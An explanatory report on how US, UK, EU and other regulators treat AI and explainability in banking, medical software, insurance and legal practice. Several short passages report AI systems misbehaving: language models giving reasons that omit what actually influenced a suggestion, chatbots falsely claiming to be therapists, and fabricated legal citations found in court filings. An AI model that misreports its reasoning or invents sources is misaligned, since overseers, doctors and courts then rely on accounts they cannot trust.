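While Regulation B protects applicants, bank supervisors worry that a bad model could lose the bank money or lead it into poor decisions. From 2011, US banks built their model risk management (their systems for listing, testing, approving and monitoring models) around a letter known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank supervisors replaced it. They are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

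The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) also replaced a 2021 statement about models for detecting money laundering. The OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists further documents the agency was rescinding, including its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

Under the new guidance, validation usually comes before a model's first use and has three parts. Validators assess whether the design is sound, compare the model's outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring its performance. To assess the design, they may examine the theory behind the model, but the Federal Reserve accepts that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. The guidance does not define interpretability measures, require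 any particular one, or set a level that a model must reach. In context, the term probably includes post hoc methods as well as the study of a model's internal computation.

The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, including language models, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to a footnote. It still covers other AI models, such as one trained on past loans to predict default. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that produces quantitative estimates, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as narrower than the 2011 definition.

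Despite the exclusion, the guidance can still give banks reason to check a language model's output. If a language model extracts income figures from bank statements for a statistical scorecard, the scorecard is still a model under the guidance, and validators should assess the quality of its inputs. They would therefore have reason to check a sample of the figures against the statements, even though nobody has to validate the language model itself. For tools outside the guidance's scope, the Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls.

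The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The supervisors state that they will not criticize a bank for non-compliance, and they expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But they note in another footnote that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from managing model risk poorly. Federal banking law gives them power to order a bank to stop such practices.

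An examiner could not fault a bank simply for lacking the validation report that the guidance describes. But if the bank had let an untested model approve thousands of loans that later defaulted, the examiner could treat the lack of testing as an unsafe practice. The same power should apply to an untested language model, whether or not the guidance counts it as a model.

### The gap the exclusion left

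The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* welcomes the removal of rules that did not suit language models but objects that supervisors put nothing in their place. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its generative AI and who challenges the results. That seems right, because supervisors still have power over unsafe practices. The article also relies on a finding by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This finding supports the argument less well, because the Act's broad definition of a rule determines what agencies must submit to Congress, and a document can meet that definition without being enforceable against a bank.

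Harker (2026) argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners could use their existing tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely, even without new federal rules.

In April the supervisors promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) shows that their joint work on AI was still pending in May. A request for information only asks for comments, so it would not directly impose duties on banks. The OCC report it discusses listed lack of explainability among the main difficulties with advanced AI, along with privacy, cybersecurity and validation. The report found that banks were using generative AI mostly for productivity and customer service, and might extend it to "material financial decisions".

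### What OCC examiners look for

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its own examiners a framework for reviewing such systems. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), numbered Bulletin 2026-54, takes its unusual name from an executive order of September 2026. The term does not refer to machines that surpass people. In the OCC's definition it covers the technologies that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with their promise and potential, so an ordinary customer-service chatbot qualifies. (The agency used AI to help prepare the framework and had a person review and approve the text.)

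The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no expectations for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. Many will read it closely anyway because it describes what an examiner may look at, and the law firm Morrison Foerster recommends it to clients for that reason. It applies only to banks that the OCC supervises.

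The framework has sixteen components in six groups, which the OCC calls pillars. The right-hand column below applies each pillar to a language model that recommends loan refusals, using illustrative questions that do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it concerns | A question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may take | Can the model only recommend a refusal, or can it also send the letter? |
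| Risk | What follows if an output or action is wrong | How many applicants would a fault affect before anyone noticed? |
| Control | Preventing unauthorised or unsafe actions | Who approves each refusal, and which customer files can the model open? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Which executive answers for the refusals? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | How would the bank handle applications with the model switched off? |
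| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Did anyone repeat the tests after the vendor's last update? |

Examiners should scrutinize systems more closely where failure would do more harm. The OCC offers an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. It recommends judging risk by the consequences, the authority the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

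Under that approach, a bank could use one language model for several tasks and place each task in a different tier. Drafting meeting minutes has small consequences, and a colleague can correct any mistakes. Recommending loan refusals affects customers directly, though an officer may still review each one. If the bank lets the model send refusals without review, the risk rises sharply even though the model hasn't changed. Tiers therefore apply to uses of a model, and an inventory that lists only models would miss these differences in risk.

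Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the framework's definitions of two kinds of human control. Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it. Human-on-the-loop means a person actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A supervisor watching a model send 10,000 letters an hour probably could not intervene effectively, even with the authority to do so.

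The framework also restores part of what the April guidance left out. According to Morrison Foerster, some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for generative AI, with adjustments for how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary between identical runs, and how much the bank depends on a vendor that continuously updates the model. These features make it hard to rely on a single validation of a language model. For the more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also document and test how it would suspend a system and operate without it.

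### How much explainability counts for examiners

The framework lists explainability as one of nine factors that a bank could weigh when it classifies a use, along with others such as reversibility, autonomy and data sensitivity. None of its sixteen components is devoted to explainability. A model that is hard to explain might therefore need stronger controls or closer testing, but examiners have no instruction to reject it for that reason alone.

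The framework leaves banks' other legal duties unchanged, and Morrison Foerster notes the OCC's warning that an opaque system can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. In lending, those duties include Regulation B's requirement to explain why an applicant was refused. A bank can use human review and frequent tests to make up for poor explainability when the concern is its own safety, but monitoring doesn't supply the reason for a refusal.

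A bank may find it easier to use an opaque model to detect fraud in its own accounts than to use an equally opaque one to refuse loans, even if both affect the same amount of money.

### Would strict explainability rules exclude the best models?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, worry that supervisors could ask for too much explanation. Guidance on model risk often implies a need for explainability without naming it, for instance by requiring validators to understand a model's design or documents that let an outsider follow how it works. A supervisor who applied such wording strictly could force a bank to reject a complex model that predicts losses better than a simple one. The bank would then understand its risks less well because it would rely on worse predictions.

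In their view, existing techniques for explaining complex models don't remove the conflict, because the explanations can be inaccurate or unstable. They propose that supervisors openly accept a trade-off in which a bank could use a model with limited explainability if it performs better and the bank adds suitable safeguards, such as closer monitoring and human oversight. Supervisors would also need staff with the skills to judge whether those safeguards work.

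Supervisors would be stricter about the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, the money a bank must be able to lose without failing. A model that understates risk can endanger the bank. Supervisors could limit complex models to certain kinds of risk, or impose an output floor, which stops a model from reducing the capital requirement too far. The floor limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands how the model works. With a floor of 72.5%, a bank whose standard calculation gives €100 million would need at least €72.5 million, even if its own model put the figure at €50 million.

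The argument depends on evidence that the complex model is better, and in lending that evidence is incomplete. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so when a new model rejects applicants whom the old one would have approved, the bank normally can't find out how many would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them, at some cost. A language model's skill at other tasks also doesn't establish that it predicts default better than a statistical model trained on the bank's own loans.

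The law also limits the proposal, because supervisors can relax their own guidance but can't waive an applicant's statutory right to reasons. In the United States, a lender that could not state the principal reasons for a refusal would break the law, even if it had the most accurate model available. The trade-off that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe is therefore available mostly for uses such as risk forecasting, where no customer has a right to an explanation. EU lenders will face a similar limit when the AI Act's duties for credit scoring begin in December 2027.

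### The United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore

US model risk guidance excludes language models, but supervisors in three other financial centres include them in theirs, either through a broad definition or by name.

| Country | Main document | Status | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2 | Unenforceable guidance, April 2026 | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | Supervisory Statement SS1/23 from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) | Supervisory expectations, in effect since May 2024 | Within the definition of a model |
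| Canada | Guideline E-23 from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions | Guideline; new version takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Within a definition that names AI and machine learning |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Put out for consultation in November 2025, with a proposed transition of 12 months | Named, including generative AI and agents |

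The UK Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) includes methods with qualitative outputs in its definition of a model, while the US definition requires quantitative estimates. A language model that reads a file and recommends "refuse" therefore easily fits the UK definition. The PRA suggests that banks may consider a model's interpretability and explainability when they rate its complexity, so poor explainability can lead to closer scrutiny in the UK too. The PRA's statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

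Canada's new guideline will cover insurers as well as banks. The 2017 version, which is for deposit-taking institutions, applies until May 2027. Singapore has been the most direct, drafting guidance specifically for AI. All three are proportionate, meaning that a bank does more for more important models.

A bank operating in both London and New York could reasonably list its language models in one inventory and validate them to the British standard everywhere. If it followed only the American definition, it would have a gap in London and little evidence to give an OCC examiner who asked whether its controls work.

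The countries differ more in what a refused applicant can demand. Under UK data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a lender that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the applicant about it and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In Canada, Quebec's privacy law lets people ask a business, such as a provincially regulated lender, for the reasons and main factors behind a fully automated decision.

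Singapore's voluntary 2018 principles call for a firm to explain, on request, which data it used in an AI-driven decision and how the data affected the result. Regulation B in the United States does not require an explanation of how the data affected the result, but applicants can enforce the regulation in court.

### Securities firms and insurers

US brokers have no special duty to explain AI models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, reminded them in June 2024 that its existing binding rules apply to generative AI whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. Firms must supervise their activities, and FINRA's rules on fair and accurate communications cover what a chatbot writes to customers. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive software, but it withdrew them in June 2025.

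When a broker recommends an investment to an ordinary customer, Regulation Best Interest requires the broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation serves that customer. A broker who passes on a language model's suggestion without examining the investment or the customer's finances would struggle to show that they had such a basis. A convincing explanation from the model would not help much, because the rule concerns the broker's own basis for the advice.

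Insurance supervision in the United States belongs mainly to the states. In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin asking insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI systems, and more than 20 states have issued versions of it. The bulletin is guidance, but the laws it cites on unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices are binding and apply to decisions made with AI. In a 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing, New York's Department of Financial Services warned insurers that they may not use a vendor's trade secrets to excuse vague reasons for an adverse decision. Colorado passed a statute in 2021 that prohibits insurers from using algorithms and outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate.

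EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, issued an opinion in August 2025 on AI systems that are neither prohibited nor high-risk under the AI Act. The opinion is relevant to claims handling because the Act does not list it as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to match their controls to the risk and adapt explanations to their audience, so a customer whose claim fails should get plain reasons, while an auditor should get technical records. The opinion applies existing insurance law and gives customers no new rights.

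## What healthcare requires

In US medicine, explainability helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device. Software that suggests diagnoses to a doctor can be exempt if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for each suggestion. Otherwise it is a device, and its maker may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. US lenders, by contrast, must give reasons for every refusal, whatever technology they use.

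### When clinical software is a medical device

Congress created the test in 2016, in what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a clinical guideline.
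- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA reads the statute's conditions. Unlike the statute, this guidance does not bind the agency or anyone else. It classes a single blood glucose result as medical information and repeated readings from a continuous monitor as a pattern. A radiologist's written report is also medical information, but the scan is an image. A language model that works only on text can therefore meet the conditions on inputs fairly easily, but one that also reads scans cannot.

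### What independent review demands of a language model

The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply regardless of how complex the software is or whether it is proprietary.

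These requirements call for more than a general description of a model, but they don't require anyone to trace its activations. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling states its purpose and users. The FDA still considers it a device because the labelling does not adequately disclose the inputs or show that the test data were independent of the training data, and because the doctor cannot find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendation.

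The reasons a language model gives for a suggestion may omit something that influenced it, as Arcuschin and colleagues found with loans. It is safer for a developer to give the doctor evidence that can be checked without knowing how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model suggests heart failure and displays the note about swollen ankles, the abnormal blood test, and the guideline criteria that these findings meet. If the findings support the diagnosis, the doctor has grounds for it even if something else led the model to suggest it.

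One of the FDA's examples supports this approach. A tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes the test partly because it shows how the patient's details match the criteria in named guidelines. But the FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Under a strict reading, that could require a faithful explanation, which a language model's developer would struggle to provide.

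When the model chooses which evidence to show, a doctor may see only the findings in favour of heart failure and not learn that the model overlooked a normal heart scan. Developers also have a reason to make the model work from named guidelines. The FDA would regulate a tool that drafts radiology reports if its diagnosis used information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources, and a language model answering from its training alone seems at risk of falling under this rule.

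The FDA considers urgency to rule out independent review, because a doctor making a critical decision in minutes is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the software's advice. The agency is concerned about automation bias, which can lead doctors to follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it.

### What changed in January 2026

Critics objected that the FDA's 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute, according to the law firm Covington (2026). In a letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias. The 2026 guidance still relies on automation bias and supports it with one 2004 conference paper on time-critical decision systems in aeronautics. Trials in which wrong advice from language models misled clinicians now provide better evidence for the concern.

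The main change, published on 6 January, is that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the rest of the test. One example is a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would previously have regulated such predictions, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*. The FDA will still regulate a version that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

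This policy is less secure than an exemption in the statute, because the FDA can change its enforcement plans without Congress. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made the January changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for revisions of this size. The FDA reissued the document on 29 January with a minor correction, and that version is current.

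### One tool on both sides of the line

A tool for doctors in an outpatient clinic might use a language model to read a patient's notes, letters and laboratory results, write a half-page summary, and list possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. For a patient who is tired and breathless, it lists heart failure, anaemia and lung disease. Each suggestion links to passages in the record and to a published guideline, and the tool flags missing test results. If the labelling also describes how the developer built and tested the tool, it probably falls outside the definition of a medical device.

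Small changes to the product would alter that answer.

| Change to the tool | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It lists only heart failure, because the alternatives are highly improbable | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Only one option is clinically appropriate |
| It lists only heart failure, although anaemia is still plausible | Device | It gives a specific diagnosis instead of options |
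| It drops the links and doesn't show which findings mattered | Device | The doctor cannot independently review the basis |
| It reads the chest X-ray instead of the radiologist's report | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| It alerts emergency staff to possible sepsis | Device | Staff have too little time to review the basis |
| It sends the diagnoses to the patient | Device | The user is not a health professional |

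The same language model, with the same weights, could power every version except the one that reads X-rays. The test also sets no minimum accuracy. A highly accurate tool is a device if it doesn't show its sources, while a less accurate one that does may reach patients without any FDA check on its performance. A hospital that buys an exempt tool therefore has to evaluate its performance itself.

The links also help only if doctors use them. If the summary leaves out a new drug that can cause breathlessness, a doctor who reads nothing else sees only the facts the model selected, and so may accept heart failure as the cause.

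### Change plans and the UpDoc app

Makers of AI devices usually seek FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA has no general rule that a device's model must be explainable. In joint principles from 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts recommend telling users about a device's purpose, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A draft FDA guidance of January 2025 covers labelling and monitoring throughout an AI device's life.

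A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, the law has let the agency approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker lists future changes and specifies how it will test each one. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, 10.2% of new AI clearances included such a plan by 2025. These plans suit changes that the maker controls, but a maker that uses an outside vendor's language model cannot easily describe in advance what the next version will do differently.

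The plan for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how specific the FDA's terms can be. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists five categories of permitted change, including new insulin products, extra dosing features and languages such as Spanish. None of the categories mentions replacing a language model. Updated software must pass every automated test and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. Imported glucose readings must match manually entered ones exactly.

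### Whether the FDA has authorised a language model

The FDA cleared UpDoc on 23 December 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company describes it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". But a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive after August 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which used generative AI.

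UpDoc's design probably explains the disagreement. A clinician sets the type of insulin, the dose limits and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by typing or speaking, and the software calculates the dose from the clinician's rules. The FDA's summary mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. Despite its title, Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) adds that the company's June announcement may have been about a later clearance. On the public record, the FDA has cleared a dose calculator that patients can talk to, but has not authorised a language model to make clinical decisions.

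Keeping the dose calculation outside the language model is a strong control because the model cannot invent a dose. But, as Innolitics points out, the model may still pass the wrong facts to the calculator. If a patient says "one fifteen" and the model records a glucose reading of 150, the calculator will calculate a dose correctly, but from the wrong number. Asking the patient to confirm the reading first would catch many such errors.

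Other products are in development, including software that drafts radiology reports (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, company announcement, November 2026). The FDA has given the same designation to several other generative tools. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit it to sell the device.

### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

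The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee has met twice to discuss generative AI. In November 2024 it discussed how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. In November 2025 it discussed mental health, and experts raised concerns about people seeking support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claim to be therapists. According to a report on Mondaq, experts also wanted to distinguish products that people obtain directly from those a clinician prescribes and oversees.

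On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, though many companies had expected draft guidance next. The paper proposes no policy and leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

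The paper suggests judging risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the harm a wrong output could cause. It does not explain how combinations of these two factors would correspond to the three existing classes of medical device, or settle which generative tools count as devices.

A language model can receive and produce far more texts than anyone could test. The FDA therefore draws on how the medical profession assesses doctors, through examinations, supervision and public reporting. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* describes the steps. The maker would first run large numbers of automated tests on the product exactly as it will be used. It would then confirm the results clinically by one of five methods, which range from checking past cases to a prospective study and include shadow deployment, in which the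 software runs on real cases without influencing care.

After release, the maker might repeat the automated tests, have clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before sale. This would bring useful tools to patients sooner, but monitoring detects an error only after it has occurred. Accepting more uncertainty is easier to defend when people notice errors quickly and can reverse them, as when a chatbot gives the wrong opening hours, than when a tool misses a cancer that may not become apparent for a year.

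It would also depend on companies monitoring well. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working, but "that's not always happening".

Device makers often build on another company's model. The FDA discussion paper, as Covington explains, would keep the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product. The model's developer could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, and device makers could refer to it with permission. This would help the FDA more than doctors, who would not see the file. The paper also asks how device makers can detect and respond to a vendor's model updates, such as through contracts or technical controls.

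The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them.

### The end of a federal disclosure rule

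A separate federal rule required disclosure whether or not a tool was a medical device. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified software.

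From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required certified products that included a predictive tool to give users access to 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, the data it learned from, its known risks, and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the rule probably covered language models used for decision support, but only if the developer of the certified software supplied them. The attributes described the tool in general, so they would not have explained a suggestion about a particular patient.

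ONC proposed removing these requirements, often called AI model cards, in a December 2025 rule known as HTI-5. It argued that they had not shown clinical usefulness, as the law firm Reed Smith explains, and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule eliminated the model cards but cut only 14 of the programme's 60 criteria instead of the 34 proposed, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

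ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was published on 28 October and takes effect 60 days later, on 27 December 2026, so the old duties formally continue for a few more weeks. Some parts take effect on 1 January 2027.

Vendors still have a reason to prepare much of the same information. To keep a tool outside the definition of a medical device, a developer must let doctors review the basis for the tool's recommendations, and the FDA expects that to include the data and test results. For other tools, hospitals can require the same information in their contracts. Small hospitals have less bargaining power, so the repeal will probably affect them most.

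### When insurers use AI to refuse care

Patients have stronger rights to reasons when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Federal regulations require these plans to give specific reasons for a refusal and to have a physician or other suitably expert professional review any refusal based on medical necessity. Most employer health plans must also explain the clinical judgement behind such a refusal or offer to explain it free of charge.

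A 2023 rule requires Medicare Advantage plans to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) said in February 2024 guidance that plans may use algorithms to help make these decisions if the decisions comply with the rule. If software predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing facility, the plan cannot end payment on day 14 based on the prediction alone and must check the patient's condition. CMS proposed rules on AI in November 2024 but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

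California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may make that decision. An insurer's tool must use the patient's own clinical information, may not rely solely on group data, and must be open to inspection by regulators. An insurer could still let software approve requests automatically. The law mostly does not apply to Medicare Advantage or employers' self-funded health plans, because federal law governs them. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed their own restrictions in 2025.

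A language model can read all of a patient's notes, whereas older software that compares the patient with a database may ignore them. The language model therefore seems better suited to an individual assessment, but under these rules the insurer must still establish that the notes determined the model's answer and state the real reasons in its letter.

Lawsuits have focused on whether humans made the decisions. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, families allege that the insurer used a tool called nH Predict to cut short payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. They claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't measure the tool's overall error rate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims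 because Medicare law overrides them, but allowed claims that the company broke its contracts, which promised that clinical staff would make the decisions.

A case against Cigna concerns a simpler program that matched treatments with diagnoses. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputes that account. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Neither ruling decided whether the insurer had wrongly refused care, but both suggest that an insurer can be liable if it promises human review and the review is nominal.

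The federal government is also testing AI in traditional Medicare, where most treatments need no advance approval. In a pilot called WISeR, private companies in six states have used AI since January 2026 to screen requests for selected services. Only licensed clinicians can refuse a request, but the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, which gives them a financial reason to refuse more.

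### The EU, the UK and the World Health Organization

In the EU, software intended by its developer to suggest diagnoses for individual patients is generally a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, even if the doctor can check its sources. Such software normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it. That requirement also makes it a high-risk system under the AI Act, whose duties for these products begin in August 2028. The outpatient tool that is probably unregulated in the United States would need an outside assessment in the EU.

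The Medical Device Regulation requires developers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. If a language model lists heart failure first in one run and anaemia first in the next, from the same record, its developer would struggle to show repeatability. The regulation also requires makers to monitor devices after sale. In December 2025 the Commission proposed revising the regulation, including its rule for classifying software.

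The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), also looks at what the developer intends. It explained in 2023 that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, while one adapted for a medical purpose is likely to be. In guidance published in April 2025, NHS England advised that software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations is probably a medical device. In Britain, the outpatient tool might therefore be regulated as a medical device because of its summary, even if it suggested no diagnoses.

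British device makers have had stricter duties to monitor their devices and report incidents since June 2025. The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it and companies test ways to assess new kinds of AI device. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on future rules.

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several types of data, such as text and images. The guidance makes more than 40 non-binding recommendations. It advises governments to have an agency assess and approve such models for healthcare, and developers to design them to perform well-defined tasks with the necessary accuracy. When organisations deploy a model on a large scale, the WHO wants independent auditors to examine its effects and publish the results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and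 disability. The FDA's discussion paper relies more on monitoring by the maker, which has a commercial interest in the results.

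## What courts and the legal profession require

The rules for lawyers require little understanding of how a language model works. A lawyer is responsible for every statement in a document they file, whatever tool drafted it, so the rules mostly require someone to check the output. Checking works fairly well for legal research, because a lawyer can look up a case and read it without knowing why the model cited it. It works less well when a party offers a model's output as evidence, since there may be no independent record to check it against.

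### What lawyers must do

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary organisation of US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is guidance on interpreting the ABA's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in the form their state has adopted. England and Wales have no separate conduct code for AI, but the binding codes for solicitors and barristers contain similar duties.

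| Duty | What the ABA advises | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Understand the tool's abilities and limits, and check its output as far as the task requires | Provide a competent service |
| Confidentiality | Get the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from it | Keep clients' affairs confidential unless the client consents or the law allows disclosure |
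| Candour | Make sure that legal authorities are real and accurately described, and correct false statements to the court | Do not mislead the court (for barristers, the ban covers doing so knowingly or recklessly), and put forward only arguable points |
| Supervision | Set clear policies on AI and train staff to follow them | Remain accountable for work done by others |
| Fees | Charge for the time spent, not the time saved | Solicitors must give clients the best possible information about cost |

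The ABA's standard of competence does not require lawyers to be experts in AI. How much of a tool's output they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, the ABA accepts that a lawyer using a model to summarise hundreds of contracts need not reread every one if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set and found them accurate. As with a bank's validation, that result may no longer apply if the vendor replaces the model or the next contracts are of a different kind.

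The ABA warns that a tool that learns from one client's information might reveal it while working for another. A standard sentence in the firm's engagement letter is not enough to obtain a client's informed consent to the use of such a tool. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes giving a tool the facts for a court document may charge for that time and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours that drafting by hand would have taken.

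Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure binds anyone who signs a filing, including people who represent themselves. By signing, they certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. Some courts have added wording aimed at AI errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions one state's new requirement to verify that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited".

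The leading English decision is the High Court's June 2025 judgment in two cases heard together, Ayinde and Al-Haroun. In Al-Haroun, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. It also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to make sure this happens. Penalties can range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

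### How many courts have found fabricated material

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the main public list of decisions about false material generated by AI, usually citations of cases that do not exist. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. A copy of Charlotin's page from April listed 1,352 cases.

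Vaquill's analysis of the US entries found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026. Of the 587, 116 led to a professional sanction. Among entries that listed a sum of money above $1, the median was $3,000.

These figures leave out the larger number of false citations that no court has discussed, and they include some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, as Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases*. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, so the figures can't be used to work out how often such filings contain errors. Part of the increase may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully.

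Counts for Britain vary with the definition. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker reached 100 confirmed and suspected UK cases in October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched only published judgments from England and Wales in 2026 and found at least 25 affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

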